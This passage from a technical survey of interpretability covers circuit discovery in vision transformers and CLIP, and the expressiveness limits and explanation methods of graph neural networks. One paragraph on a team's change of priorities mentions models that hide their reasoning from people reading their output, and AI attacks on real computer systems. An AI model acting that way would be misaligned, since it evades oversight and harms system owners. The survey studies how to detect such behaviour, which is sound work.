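and p is the probability that a run leaves out any given image. With τ = 0.9 and p = 0.9, r is 4. To see why, suppose someone changes four images. A run leaves out all four with probability 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66, and such a run cannot be affected. At most 34% of the runs can therefore change, so a component that more than 90% of runs included still has a majority. With five changes this argument no longer works, because 41% of the runs could change. The guarantee has a cost, since each run sees only about a tenth of the examples. It also holds only with a chosen level of confidence, because the program estimates the shares from a limited number of runs.

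Tests on two ResNets and a vision transformer used ImageNet and four sets of less typical images. On the less typical images, the certified circuits were up to 56% more accurate than those from the ordinary searches, with up to 41% fewer neurons. A circuit for African crocodiles kept a neuron for teeth and left out an unstable one for birds.

Stability is useful but doesn't make a circuit correct. If every photograph of a crocodile included water, a neuron that detects water could pass every vote. The method also adds no explanation of what the selected neurons compute together.

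### Connections in vision transformers

Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through Circuits*, search for edges instead of neurons. Their method, Vi-CD, adapts ACDC to vision transformers. The nodes are attention heads and MLP blocks, and the edges are the connections between them through the residual stream. To make the search practical, they merge the inputs of all the heads in a layer into one node, which reduces the number of edges by a factor of roughly the number of heads.

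Corrupted inputs are harder to make for images than for text, where changing a single word is often enough. Żukowska and colleagues used photographs in which software had replaced the object with plausible background as their corrupted inputs. For each class, they took 128 photographs that the model classified correctly. The program then prunes edges as ACDC does, using the score for the correct class as the measure.

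In a standard vision transformer, the circuits Vi-CD found kept fewer than 10% of the edges and still classified the target class almost perfectly. EAP-IG needed about ten times as many edges for similar accuracy, and plain attribution patching did little better than removing edges at random. Vi-CD's drawback is that it has to patch every edge at least once.

Accuracy on the target class can overstate how well a circuit works, because a circuit that labeled every image "zebra" would get a perfect score on zebras. However, Żukowska and colleagues report that combining the circuits for two classes gives a working classifier for those classes without further training, which suggests that the circuits are more specific than that. Circuits for related classes also overlapped more. For example, the circuits for two corgi breeds were similar, and the revolver circuit resembled the rifle circuits.

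When Żukowska and colleagues repeated the search for the same class with different photographs, the overlap between circuits (shared edges divided by all distinct edges in the two circuits) was between 0.6 and 0.8. At that overlap, two circuits of 100 edges each would share 75 to 89 edges. They attribute the differences to redundancy in the model, which may have several partly overlapping ways to recognise a class. *Certified Circuits* treats such differences as a sign that the search has fitted the particular examples. Testing whether the edges unique to one circuit can replace those unique to the other could help compare these explanations.

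### Steering CLIP away from written words

Żukowska and colleagues also tested whether their circuits could protect OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, from misleading text in images. To find the relevant circuit, they reversed the usual roles, using the image with text as the clean input and the image without text as the corrupted input. The resulting circuit should carry the influence of the text.

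For each component in the circuit, they computed a direction v, the average difference between its activations with and without the text. When the model then processes a new image, they remove the part of the activation h that points along v:

$$h_{new} = h - \alpha \, \text{ReLU}(c)\, v, \quad c = \frac{h \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert^2}$$

With h = (3, 1), v = (1, 0) and α = 1, c is 3 and the new activation is (0, 1). If h is (−3, 1), the ReLU gives zero and nothing changes. The results, averaged over the attack words, were as follows:

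| Added text | Successful attacks | Accuracy on attacked images | Accuracy on ordinary images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 39.1% → 2.8% | 34.7% → 50.0% | 57.0% → 55.8% |
| Small | 39.4% → 1.6% | 34.7% → 49.1% | 57.1% → 55.7% |
| Bezel-style | 39.5% → 3.1% | 34.4% → 45.0% | 57.1% → 49.9% |

Random circuits of the same size did not produce this pattern, so the effect depends on which connections are chosen. However, accuracy on attacked images did not return to its ordinary level, and protecting against bezel-style text lowered accuracy on ordinary images by about seven percentage points.

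This is good causal evidence that the text influences the model's output through the circuit. It doesn't show how the model reads a word or why the word outweighs the object. A whole MLP block is one node in these circuits, and Żukowska and colleagues leave finding which of its neurons matter to later work.

### How the replacement values shape the circuit

Every search must replace the parts it removes with something, and the choice of replacement can change which parts count as the circuit. Suppose a unit for zebras computes ReLU(stripes + grass − 5), and a photograph gives 3 for stripes and 4 for grass, so the output is 2. If the search takes its replacement values from a corrupted image that shows the same savannah without the zebra, the grass signal is still 4. Replacing it doesn't change the output, so the search drops the edge from the grass signal to the zebra unit. If the search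 replaces the grass signal with zero instead, the output falls to 0, and the search keeps the edge.

Żukowska and colleagues chose the first approach to keep incidental background out of the circuit. But the unit still depends on the grass signal, which reaches it through an edge not counted as part of the circuit. Someone investigating whether a classifier relies on snow to identify wolves would need a corrupted image without the snow. Using zeros instead requires no corrupted image, but it can put the network in a state that no photograph produces. Rajaram and colleagues used zeros in most of their tests and photographs of bananas in another.

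A search through thousands of components can also find something that looks meaningful by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Standard analyses found brain regions that seemed to predict the people's emotions, because the researchers had run many comparisons without correcting for their number. Méloux and colleagues warn that even causal methods can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, and they recommend testing each explanation against specific alternatives. The random circuits in the steering experiment provide one such test, and running the same search on an untrained network would provide another.

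A circuit that passes these controls is still only a sufficient subgraph, and someone has to work out its algorithm. None of the four image searches led to anything like the hand-written copy of the curve circuit. More recent work also changes the units of the search. In *Cross-Model Circuit Discovery*, Thasarathan, Kowal and colleagues train sparse features across the layers of two vision models at once to find out how much computation the models share when both recognise a rabbit.

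### A change of aims

Some of the largest interpretability teams have meanwhile moved away from trying to explain whole networks. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Smith, Neel Nanda, Arthur Conmy and others describe how their team at Google DeepMind turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to work that is directly useful for AI safety.

Cammarata's October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that researchers gave up on neurons too early. He trained versions of InceptionV1 with later architectural improvements and found that 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original. He also withdraws the best-known example of superposition, the car signal spread over dog neurons, because no later neuron uses that combination. Cammarata calls his view a working hypothesis. If it holds up, automatic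 searches could return circuits whose nodes people can understand, though researchers would still have to explain the connections between them.

Anthropic's interpretability team, which publishes the successor to the Distill articles, announced a change in priorities on 3 December 2026. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team had long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. It now prioritises research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, along with studies of model cognition at other levels of abstraction. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only the text may miss misbehaviour. Another is the need to investigate incidents, including attacks by AI systems on real computer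 systems. According to Lindsey, these investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted or what in its context drove the decision.

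## Where a circuit could be located in a graph network

A circuit in InceptionV1 is a subgraph of the network. The term is unambiguous there because the input is an image. In a graph network, the input is also a graph, so "subgraph" could mean part of the input, part of the network, or part of a third graph that combines the two.

### Three graphs

Take a network with three layers of 16 neurons and apply it to a ring of six nodes.

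- The input graph is the ring, with six nodes and six edges.
- The model computation graph has one vertex per neuron, 3 × 16 = 48 in all. It is the same for every input.
- The unrolled computation graph has a copy of every neuron for every node of the ring, 48 × 6 = 288 in all. It changes whenever the input graph does.

In a GCN, 2 × 16 × 16 = 512 weights connect these three layers. Each of the ring's six nodes receives values from itself and its two neighbours, so each weight appears 6 × 3 = 18 times in the unrolled graph, which has 512 × 18 = 9,216 connections between the layers.

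The term "computation graph" can be confusing because, as He and colleagues point out, some papers on graph networks use it for the layered message passing. This is a tree that starts at one node and branches to its neighbours, then to their neighbours. For a node of the ring, the levels of the tree have 1, 2, 4 and 8 entries, because a node appears again each time a path returns to it. The tree shows where a node's information comes from but contains no neurons.

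General definitions of a circuit don't specify which graph to use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines a circuit as a subgraph of the computational graph for "a fixed model computation", with components or features as its nodes. Under this definition, the ring's computational graph could have 48 or 288 vertices.

### Four candidate definitions

The four categories below are not standard terminology and do not come from any of the works cited. The made-up nitro detector from earlier, ReLU(3 × own nitrogen entry + summed oxygen entry − 4), can illustrate all four.

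| A circuit is | In nitromethane | What this leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Neurons and weights shared by all nodes | The detector, its weights 3 and 1, and its bias −4 | Where in the molecule the detector is active |
| (b) A subgraph of the unrolled graph | The detector's copy at the nitrogen, with inputs from the nitrogen and both oxygens | Whether the same thing happens in other molecules |
| (c) A subgraph of the input | The nitrogen, both oxygens and the bonds between them | How the network uses these atoms |
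| (d) Detectors of small graph patterns, joined by weights into detectors of larger ones | The nitro detector feeding a detector for "carbon attached to a nitro group" | Any computation that does not correspond to a recognisable pattern |

He and colleagues use definition (a), because they want a circuit that applies to many input graphs. An analyst who has such a circuit can work out its copies on any molecule. Recovering the circuit from its copies is harder, because the analyst has to compare the copies on many molecules to find what they have in common.

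*Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2026) gives examples of circuits under definition (b). It lists paths as sequences of node-neuron pairs, with each path's relevance to the prediction. One path goes through neuron 0 at node 24, neuron 9 at node 20, neuron 5 at node 21 and neuron 1 at node 22. Another goes through the same four neurons at nodes 2, 1, 2 and 1, and has the same relevance, 0.037. These paths are two circuits under definition (b) but one under definition (a).

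Many methods for explaining single predictions return subgraphs of the input, as in definition (c), but these don't show how the network computes the prediction. For example, a second network could find nitro groups in two steps. A first-layer neuron computes ReLU(own oxygen entry + summed nitrogen entry − 1), which is 1 at each oxygen bonded to a nitrogen. A second-layer neuron adds up the first neuron's values over a node's neighbours and subtracts 1, which gives 2 − 1 = 1 at the nitrogen. The input subgraph can't distinguish this network from the first, which needs only one layer, because both rely on the same three atoms and two bonds.

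Definition (d) most closely matches the curve circuit, in which detectors of short curves feed detectors of longer ones. For example, a second-layer neuron could compute ReLU(own carbon entry + summed nitro detector − 1), assuming the first layer passes on which atoms are carbon. At the carbon of nitromethane, this gives 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. Such a circuit also satisfies definition (a), but identifying one requires evidence about what each neuron detects. That evidence may be hard to get. Pertl, Xuanyuan and Liò (2025), in *Superposition in Graph Neural Networks*, argue that message passing mixes many neighbours' features into a fixed-width vector, which encourages features to share neurons.

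### Reading weights without a grid

In the curve circuit, the positive weights in a grid formed a visible curve. A GCN has only one weight for each pair of neurons, applied equally to every neighbour, so the analyst has to work out the pattern from the weights and the bias together. With a bias of −3 instead of −4, the nitro detector would also respond to a nitrogen with one oxygen, because 3 + 1 − 3 = 1.

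Graph networks are easier to analyze than image models in one respect, because they need no rotated copies of a neuron. InceptionV1 needs ten curve detectors for different angles, but a message-passing neuron responds the same way however one draws the graph. Researchers can still look at the inputs that excite a neuron most, and they can add an exact pattern to a graph, much as the circuits researchers drew curves. But they can't average responses by position, because graphs have no coordinate system that stays the same from one input to the next.

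Feature visualisation is harder to transfer. Yuan, Tang and colleagues (2020), in *XGNN*, give three reasons:

- An edge either exists or doesn't, so a program cannot adjust it by small steps as it adjusts the brightness of a pixel.
- People can often recognise something in an abstract image, but an abstract graph means little to them.
- The result may break rules of the domain, for example by giving an atom too many bonds.

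### Graphs generated to maximise a response

Yuan and colleagues train a second network, the generator, to build a graph one edge at a time. Each new edge connects two existing nodes or attaches a new one. The generator is trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward after each step. The reward is higher when the classifier gives the target class a probability above chance, both for the current graph and for ten completed versions of it. Breaking a rule, such as the limit on an atom's bonds, lowers the reward.

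Yuan and colleagues first applied this method to a classifier that separates graphs with cycles from graphs without them. The graphs it generated for the "cyclic" class always contained cycles, and those for the "acyclic" class never did. They concluded that the classifier very likely detects cycles.

The generated graphs also fit a simpler explanation, in which the classifier used the average number of neighbours per node without detecting any cycle. A connected graph with n nodes has n − 1 edges if it has no cycle and at least n if it has one, so this average is below 2 without a cycle and at least 2 with one. The classifier could have computed it, because it received each node's number of neighbours as input and averaged over all nodes at the end. A graph made of a triangle and a separate pair of joined nodes could help test this explanation, because it contains a cycle but has an average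 of only 8/5 = 1.6.

On MUTAG, a dataset of molecules labeled by whether they cause mutations in a bacterium, the graphs generated for the mutagenic class often contained carbon rings and nitro groups. Chlorine was common in the graphs for the other class. But when the generator had to start from a chlorine atom, it still produced graphs that the classifier classified as mutagenic, so chlorine alone doesn't determine the prediction.

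Wang and Shen (2022), in *GNNInterpreter*, avoid the second network by making the edges temporarily continuous. Each possible edge between nodes i and j has an adjustable number $\omega_{ij}$, which gives the probability that the edge exists:

$$\theta_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\omega_{ij}}}$$

If $\omega_{ij}$ is 0, the probability is 0.5, and if it rises to 3, the probability is about 0.95. During the search, messages pass along partial edges sampled from these probabilities, so the program can use gradients. At the end, it draws an ordinary graph in which each edge is either present or absent. The program looks for a graph $G$ that maximises

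$$\phi_c(G) + \mu \cos(\psi(G), \bar{\psi}_c)$$

Here $\phi_c$ is the score for class $c$, $\psi(G)$ is the network's internal vector for the whole graph, and $\bar{\psi}_c$ is its average over the training graphs in class $c$. The number μ sets how strongly the second term pulls the result towards typical members of the class.

On MUTAG, the example for the mutagenic class had five nitro groups. The search took about 12 seconds per class, compared with 128 for XGNN. Without the second term, the class score was much higher but the nitro groups disappeared. Image researchers had the same problem when they optimised images without regularisation. Like a learned prior in images, the term also creates uncertainty, because parts of the graph may come from the average training example rather than from what most increases the class score.

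Wang and Shen's classifier was 99.6% accurate at recognising patterns of coloured nodes, but the graph generated for a pattern called House-X didn't match the real pattern. They guessed that the classifier relied only on the number and colours of each coloured node's neighbours. To test this, they designed eight false patterns that satisfied the same rule and attached each one to 5,000 graphs. The classifier identified the false patterns as House-X in 55% to 88% of cases, and the real one in 99.8%. This is much stronger evidence for their guess than the generated graph alone, because the test could have contradicted it.

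Wang and Shen could not reproduce the XGNN results on cyclic graphs. Xuanyuan, Barbiero and colleagues (2022) argue in *Global Concept-Based Interpretability for Graph Neural Networks via Neuron Analysis* that the meaning of a generated graph is not always clear, so users have to supply an interpretation that may reflect their own bias. *GIN-Graph* (2025) addresses another weakness, that generated graphs can be unreliable, by using rules and a score to select valid ones.

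XGNN and GNNInterpreter maximise the score of an output class, so the graphs they generate don't show what individual hidden neurons detect, which is needed to describe a circuit. Maximising a hidden neuron's value summed over all nodes would be a direct counterpart of feature visualisation. *On GNN explanability with activation rules* (2024) searches the hidden layers for informative combinations of activations, then describes them in terms of interpretable features.

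### The Weisfeiler-Leman limit

The false House-X patterns worked because they matched the real one in each node's immediate surroundings. Some pairs of graphs match in this way at every distance, and no standard message-passing network can tell them apart. The Weisfeiler-Leman test, also spelled Weisfeiler-Lehman, identifies these pairs. Its simplest version, 1-WL, works as follows:

1. Give every node the same colour, or a colour that represents its input features.
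2. Give each node a new colour that records its old colour and the colours of all its neighbours, including repeats.
3. Repeat until the colours stop dividing the nodes into smaller groups. If the two graphs ever have different collections of colours, they are different graphs.

For example, a ring of four nodes and a triangle with a fourth node attached to one corner both have four nodes and four edges. After one round of the test, all nodes of the ring have the same colour because each has two neighbours. The nodes of the other graph have one, two, two and three neighbours, so the test separates the graphs by counting neighbours, without identifying the triangle.

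Xu and colleagues proved that message-passing networks can distinguish only graphs that the Weisfeiler-Lehman test can also distinguish. A network can match the test if it has enough layers and its aggregation, update and readout always give different results for different collections of inputs. A sum can meet this condition if a suitable function transforms the neighbours' vectors first.

The test can't distinguish two triangles from a hexagon when all nodes have the same features, and it also can't distinguish some pairs of real molecules. *A Survey on The Expressive Power of Graph Neural Networks* (2020) gives the example of decaprismane and dodecahedrane, which both have the formula C₂₀H₂₀. If the two belong to different classes, a standard network misclassifies at least one.

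The limit also affects what a single neuron can detect. Suppose a network sums over neighbours, has three layers and receives only the carbon atoms of a molecule. A carbon in a six-atom ring has two neighbours, each of which also has two, and so on for three steps. The middle carbon of a seven-atom chain has the same surroundings up to that distance, so every neuron has the same value at both atoms. A readout over the whole molecule could still detect the ends of the chain. If a neuron in such a network appears to detect carbon rings, a long chain would be a good test of whether it does.

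### Which patterns a network can count

*Can Graph Neural Networks Count Substructures?* (Chen, Villar and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes two ways to count a pattern. A subgraph count includes matches even if there are extra edges between their nodes, while an induced count excludes those matches. A triangle contains three two-edge paths by the subgraph count but none by the induced count, because the triangle's third edge joins the ends of each path.

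| Pattern | In two triangles | In a hexagon | Can a standard network count it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two edges that share a node, extra edge allowed | 6 | 6 | Yes |
| Two edges that share no node, extra edges allowed | 9 | 9 | Yes |
| Two edges that share a node, no extra edge | 0 | 6 | No |
| Triangle | 2 | 0 | No |

Chen and colleagues proved that message passing can't count induced copies of any connected pattern with three or more nodes. It can count subgraph copies of any star (a central node with others attached), even when the nodes and edges have features. The nitro group, a nitrogen with two oxygens attached, is a star, so a standard network can count it this way.

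For graphs without features, Arvind, Fuhlbrück and colleagues (2018), in *On Weisfeiler-Leman Invariance*, had already found every pattern whose subgraph count 1-WL determines. Apart from isolated nodes, these are the stars and the pair of separate edges. Stars are easy because they depend only on each node's number of neighbours, $\deg v$. The number of stars with $s$ outer nodes (for $s$ of at least 2) is

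$$\sum_v \binom{\deg v}{s}$$

In the hexagon and in the two triangles, every node has two neighbours, so for $s = 2$ the sum is 6 × 1 = 6. Arvind and colleagues also proved that 1-WL can't always tell whether a pattern with a cycle is present. Given such a pattern, they construct two graphs with the same number of nodes, in which every node has the same number of neighbours. One graph contains the pattern, and the other has no cycles short enough to form it.

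### Ways past the limit

One remedy is to give each node a random number as an extra feature. Gonon, Meyer-Brandis and Weber (2026), in *Universality and Approximation Rates of Graph Neural Networks with Random Features*, explain how this reveals a triangle. In a triangle, three steps can lead from a node back to itself, so the node's own number reappears at depth three of its message-passing tree. In a hexagon, three steps always end at a different node, so the number doesn't appear at that depth.

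Gonon and colleagues proved that a broad class of networks with random node features can approximate any measurable function of fixed-size graphs that doesn't depend on node order. The approximation can be made as close and as probable as desired. This doesn't guarantee that training finds the function. The network may also overfit the random numbers, and Gonon and colleagues suggest averaging its outputs over several random draws. A circuit in such a network would be harder to describe because a neuron's value at a node could change from one draw to the next.

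Architectures can also supply the missing information directly:

- Chen and colleagues apply a more powerful model to the neighbourhood around each node. In a triangle, this neighbourhood includes the edge between the node's two neighbours, while in a hexagon there is no such edge.
- *Topological Graph Neural Networks* (2021) adds a layer that can use the number of separate pieces and the number of cycles. Both numbers are 2 for the two triangles and 1 for the hexagon.
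- *Message Passing on the Edge* (2025) colours edges as well as nodes. It gives two 16-node graphs in which every node belongs to six triangles, so adding triangle counts to the nodes doesn't separate them. They differ in how many triangles contain each edge.

Higher-order networks work with groups of nodes. *Provably Powerful Graph Networks* (Maron, Ben-Hamu and colleagues, 2019) introduced a practical network that matches 3-WL, a stronger test that colours groups of three nodes. Chen and colleagues showed that this test can count every pattern of up to three nodes, including the triangle. Arvind and colleagues, who number the tests differently, report that a test of the same strength also determines the number of cycles of up to seven nodes. These more powerful networks require more computation and have larger circuit diagrams. If each neuron has a value for every ordered pair of nodes,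 the 48 neurons from the first example have 48 × 36 = 1,728 copies on a six-node graph instead of 288.

Even a network that can represent a count may learn it only approximately. *On The Expressive Power of GNN Derivatives* (2025) reports that a more expressive design had normalised errors of 0.0008 on triangles and 0.0222 on cycles of six nodes. Rounding gives exact counts only when the error is below 0.001.

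How often the limit matters depends on the task. *1-WL Expressiveness Is (Almost) All You Need* (Zopf, 2022) found that 1-WL identifies almost all graphs in most standard datasets, and concluded that expressiveness doesn't limit performance in practice. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* reaches the same conclusion for many node-labeling tasks, but lists molecular properties that depend on the number of rings among the exceptions.

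Circuit analysis needs to establish which property a network uses to separate the graphs in a dataset. A network might classify graphs with triangles correctly because their nodes also have unusual numbers of neighbours, and an analyst could then mislabel one of its neurons as a triangle detector. Pertl and colleagues, for example, found directions for cycles of three to six nodes in standard networks whose only node feature was the number of neighbours. 1-WL computes this number in its first round, so supplying it as a feature doesn't let the test distinguish any more graphs. The directions therefore can't detect cycles reliably on every graph, even if they work well on that dataset.

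## Input subgraphs as explanations of single predictions

Most methods for explaining graph networks deal with one prediction at a time instead of looking for circuits. If a network classifies a molecule as mutagenic, for example, they select a few atoms and bonds that seem to account for that prediction. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* describes the dominant version as a search for the small subgraph that is most informative about the prediction.

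### GNNExplainer

Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019), in *GNNExplainer*, gave this search its standard form. For a prediction $Y$, they look for a subgraph $G_S$ with node features $X_S$ that maximises the mutual information

$$MI(Y, (G_S, X_S)) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid G = G_S, X = X_S)$$

Here $H$ is the entropy, a measure of uncertainty. $H(Y)$ doesn't depend on the subgraph, so the best subgraph is the one that makes the network's prediction least uncertain. But entropy doesn't depend on which class has the high probability. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 have the same entropy as 0.1 and 0.9. To explain why the network predicted a particular class, Ying and colleagues instead minimise −ln P, where P is the probability of that class.

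A molecule with 20 bonds has over a million possible sets of bonds, so the program uses a soft mask:

1. It gives every edge an adjustable weight between 0 and 1 and multiplies the edge by it.
2. It masks node features in a similar way, but replaces a masked feature with a random value from the data, because zero can be an informative value.
3. It adjusts the masks by gradient descent for 100 to 300 rounds. One penalty on the sum of the weights favours small explanations, and another pushes each weight towards 0 or 1.
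4. It deletes edges below a threshold and keeps one connected piece. The analyst chooses the minimum size of the explanation, and the program sets the threshold to match.

For example, suppose a classifier applies the made-up nitro detector to nitromethane, sums its values over the atoms to get $s$, and gives the class "nitro" the probability $1/(1 + e^{5 - 10s})$. The size penalty is 0.005 per edge, the value Ying and colleagues used.

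| Bonds kept | Detector | P | −ln P | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 1 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.015 | 0.022 |
| Both N–O bonds | 1 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.010 | 0.017 |
| One N–O bond | 0 | 0.007 | 5.007 | 0.005 | 5.012 |
| None | 0 | 0.007 | 5.007 | 0 | 5.007 |

The best choice is to keep both N–O bonds and drop the C–N bond, but gradient descent might not find it. If both N–O bonds started with a weight of 0.4, the detector would compute ReLU(3 + 0.8 − 4) = 0 and its gradient would be zero, so the penalties would shrink both weights to zero.

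Ying and colleagues tested GNNExplainer on graphs with planted patterns. In one dataset, they attached 80 five-node "houses" (a square with a triangle on top) to a random graph and trained a network to label each node by its position in a house. They counted the edges of the house as the correct explanation. Across four such datasets, GNNExplainer was on average 17.1% more accurate than the alternatives, which used gradients or attention weights.

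### PGExplainer and SubgraphX

GNNExplainer has to run a new optimisation for every prediction. *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network* (Luo, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) instead trains one small network, PGExplainer, on many predictions at once. PGExplainer takes the final vectors of an edge's two nodes and predicts how likely the edge is to belong to the explanation. It has the same objective as GNNExplainer, but once trained it can explain a new graph without further optimisation, up to 108 times faster.

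Both methods score edges separately, so the highest-scoring edges may not be connected. *On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2021) introduces SubgraphX, which searches for connected subgraphs directly. It starts from the whole graph and removes one node at a time. A tree search tries many sequences of removals and returns more often to those that have scored well.

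The score is the Shapley value, which game theorists use to divide a payoff fairly among players. One player is the candidate subgraph $G_i$, and each remaining node is another. With $P$ as the set of players and $f$ as the network's output, the score is

$$\phi(G_i) = \sum_{S \subseteq P \setminus \{G_i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|P| - |S| - 1)!}{|P|!}\left[f(S \cup \{G_i\}) - f(S)\right]$$

Take the nitrogen and one oxygen of nitromethane as the candidate, and let $f$ be the output of the nitro detector.

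| Other atoms present | What the candidate adds | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1/3 |
| Carbon | 0 | 1/6 |
| Second oxygen | 1 | 1/6 |
| Both | 1 | 1/3 |

The candidate's score is 1/6 + 1/3 = 1/2, while the complete nitro group scores 1. The detector outputs 0 for the candidate alone, so running the network on just the candidate would not have shown its contribution.

SubgraphX estimates this sum from 100 random sets of nearby nodes. On molecules with about 25 atoms, it took 78 seconds per explanation, compared with 16 for GNNExplainer and 0.02 for PGExplainer (after six minutes of training). But removing the parts it selected changed the prediction by 0.55, compared with 0.19 and 0.18 for the other two.

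### Walks and message flows

A graph network uses the same edges in every layer, so a mask with one value per edge cannot show in which layer an edge mattered. *Higher-Order Explanations of Graph Neural Networks via Relevant Walks* (Schnake, Eberle and colleagues, 2020) presents GNN-LRP, a method that scores walks instead of single edges. A walk is a sequence of nodes, one per layer, in which each step either follows an edge or stays at the same node. GNN-LRP works backwards from the output, dividing each neuron's share of the output among its inputs according to how much they contributed.

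The nitro detector receives 3 from the nitrogen itself and 1 from each oxygen. Ignoring the bias, their shares are 60%, 20% and 20%. The alternative nitro network from the previous section first detects oxygens bonded to a nitrogen, then counts them at the nitrogen, so its shares are different:

| Network | Walk | Share of the output |
|---|---|---|
| One layer | Nitrogen → nitrogen | 60% |
| One layer | Oxygen → nitrogen (two walks) | 20% each |
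| Two layers | Oxygen → same oxygen → nitrogen (two walks) | 25% each |
| Two layers | Nitrogen → oxygen → nitrogen (two walks) | 25% each |

The walks therefore distinguish the two networks, which an input subgraph can't do. They are routes through the unrolled computation graph, so they show more of the computation than an input subgraph does, but less than a circuit. For example, if the one-layer detector's bias were −3 instead of −4, a single oxygen would be enough to activate it, but the shares for nitromethane would still be 60%, 20% and 20%.

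The number of walks grows quickly. In nitromethane, a step from the nitrogen can end at any of the four atoms, while a step from any other atom can end only at that atom or the nitrogen.

| Steps | Walks from the nitrogen | Walks from each other atom |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 + 3 × 2 = 10 | 2 + 4 = 6 |
| 3 | 10 + 3 × 6 = 28 | 6 + 10 = 16 |

A three-layer network therefore has 28 + 3 × 16 = 76 walks on a molecule with only three bonds. With ten layers, it would have 31,648 walks from the nitrogen alone. In its basic form, GNN-LRP needs a separate forward and backward pass for each walk.

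Later methods avoid listing every walk. *Efficient Higher-order Subgraph Attribution via Message Passing* (Xiong and colleagues, 2022) adds up the relevance of all the walks inside a chosen subgraph, and *Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* finds the highest-scoring walks in polynomial instead of exponential time. *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* (He, Rafiey and colleagues, 2025) improves on the faster, approximate version of that search. In a test on a network that computes a node's distance from the nearest infected node, where the correct path is known, its exact search recovered 99% of the paths, compared with 91% for the approximation, in about the same time.

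*FlowX* (Gui, Yuan and colleagues, 2022) also scores routes through the layers, called message flows. It starts from approximate Shapley values, then trains the scores to pick out flows that are either necessary or sufficient for the prediction.

### Positive and negative fidelity

Researchers usually evaluate an explanation by removing it from the graph, and by keeping it and removing everything else. *GInX-Eval* (2023) defines the two resulting scores, averaged over $N$ graphs:

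$$Fid_+ = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \left| p(G_i) - p(G_i \setminus h(G_i)) \right|$$

$$Fid_- = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \left| p(G_i) - p(h(G_i)) \right|$$

Here $h(G_i)$ is the explanation for graph $G_i$, and $p$ is the probability the network gives to the class in question. A high $Fid_+$ suggests that the explanation is necessary, and a low $Fid_-$ suggests that it is sufficient. *A Survey of Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2022) gives a formula that combines them:

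$$\frac{2 \times Fid_+ \times (1 - Fid_-)}{Fid_+ + (1 - Fid_-)}$$

The nitromethane classifier gives these results:

| Explanation | $Fid_+$ | $Fid_-$ | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both N–O bonds | 0.987 | 0 | 0.99 |
| One N–O bond | 0.987 | 0.987 | 0.03 |
| C–N bond | 0 | 0.987 | 0 |
| All three bonds | 0.987 | 0 | 0.99 |

The complete molecule scores as well as the correct explanation, so a fair comparison requires explanations of similar size. Redundancy can also lower $Fid_+$. In a molecule with two nitro groups, either group alone is sufficient for the prediction, so removing one barely changes it and $Fid_+$ is close to zero.

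### Planted patterns the network may not use

Comparing an explanation with a planted pattern tests the explainer only if the trained network uses that pattern. Faber and colleagues made this objection in 2021 in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*. For example, in one of the datasets built by Luo and colleagues, half the graphs contain a house and the other half a five-node cycle. A house is a five-node cycle with one extra edge, so a network could separate the classes by detecting signs of that edge. An explainer that correctly reported this would score lower than one that marked the whole house. The concern is realistic, since Wang and Shen found a classifier that usually accepted false versions of the pattern it had supposedly learned.

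Researchers have disagreed about what counts as a correct explanation on MUTAG, a dataset of molecules labeled as mutagenic or not. Ying and colleagues counted GNNExplainer's selection of a carbon ring along with nitrogen groups as a success. Yuan and colleagues, using a smaller version with 188 molecules, praised SubgraphX for selecting carbon rings. Luo and colleagues noticed that such rings are common in both classes of the full dataset, and treated GNNExplainer's selection of a ring as a mistake. All three groups judged the explanations by chemistry or the labels rather than by what the trained network had computed.

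### How to remove an edge

Fidelity scores don't require a known answer, but they depend on how the network responds to damaged graphs. Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *GNNAnatomy* that removing a subgraph often produces a graph unlike the original data. For example, cutting both N–O bonds leaves two loose oxygen atoms, which no training molecule contains. The prediction might then change because the graph is unfamiliar rather than because the removed part was evidence for it.

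*Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (2023) reports a case in which $Fid_+$ ranked explanations wrongly. The researchers started with the planted house or cycle as the explanation and gradually removed its edges. $Fid_+$ should have fallen, but it rose at first and peaked when half of the edges were missing. A randomised version of the score fell steadily, as intended. The test assumes that the network relies on the whole pattern, so it cannot fully settle which score is better. *GInX-Eval* retrains the network on the altered graphs so that they are familiar to it, but the score then no longer describes the original network.

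The word "remove" is also ambiguous. *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?* (Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni, 2026) compares deleting an edge from the graph with keeping the edge but setting its message to zero. Suppose a node averages the values 3, 6 and 9 from three neighbours, and an evaluator removes the edges that carry 6 and 9. Deleting the edges gives an average of 3/1 = 3, while zeroing the two messages gives (3 + 0 + 0)/3 = 1. In a network that sums messages, such as a GIN, both methods give 3.

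Di Mauro and colleagues built one ranking of edges with each kind of removal, then tested each ranking with both kinds. For GINs, the two tests agreed, as expected. For GCNs and a type of graph attention network, each ranking did better on the test that matched how it was built in nine of the 11 usable combinations of dataset and architecture. An explainer can therefore appear more faithful just because the evaluator removes edges in the same way. They recommend that researchers state how they removed edges and try both methods when the question doesn't determine which is appropriate. SubgraphX uses a third method, which sets node features to zero and leaves the edges in place.

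### Explanations that miss or misstate the evidence

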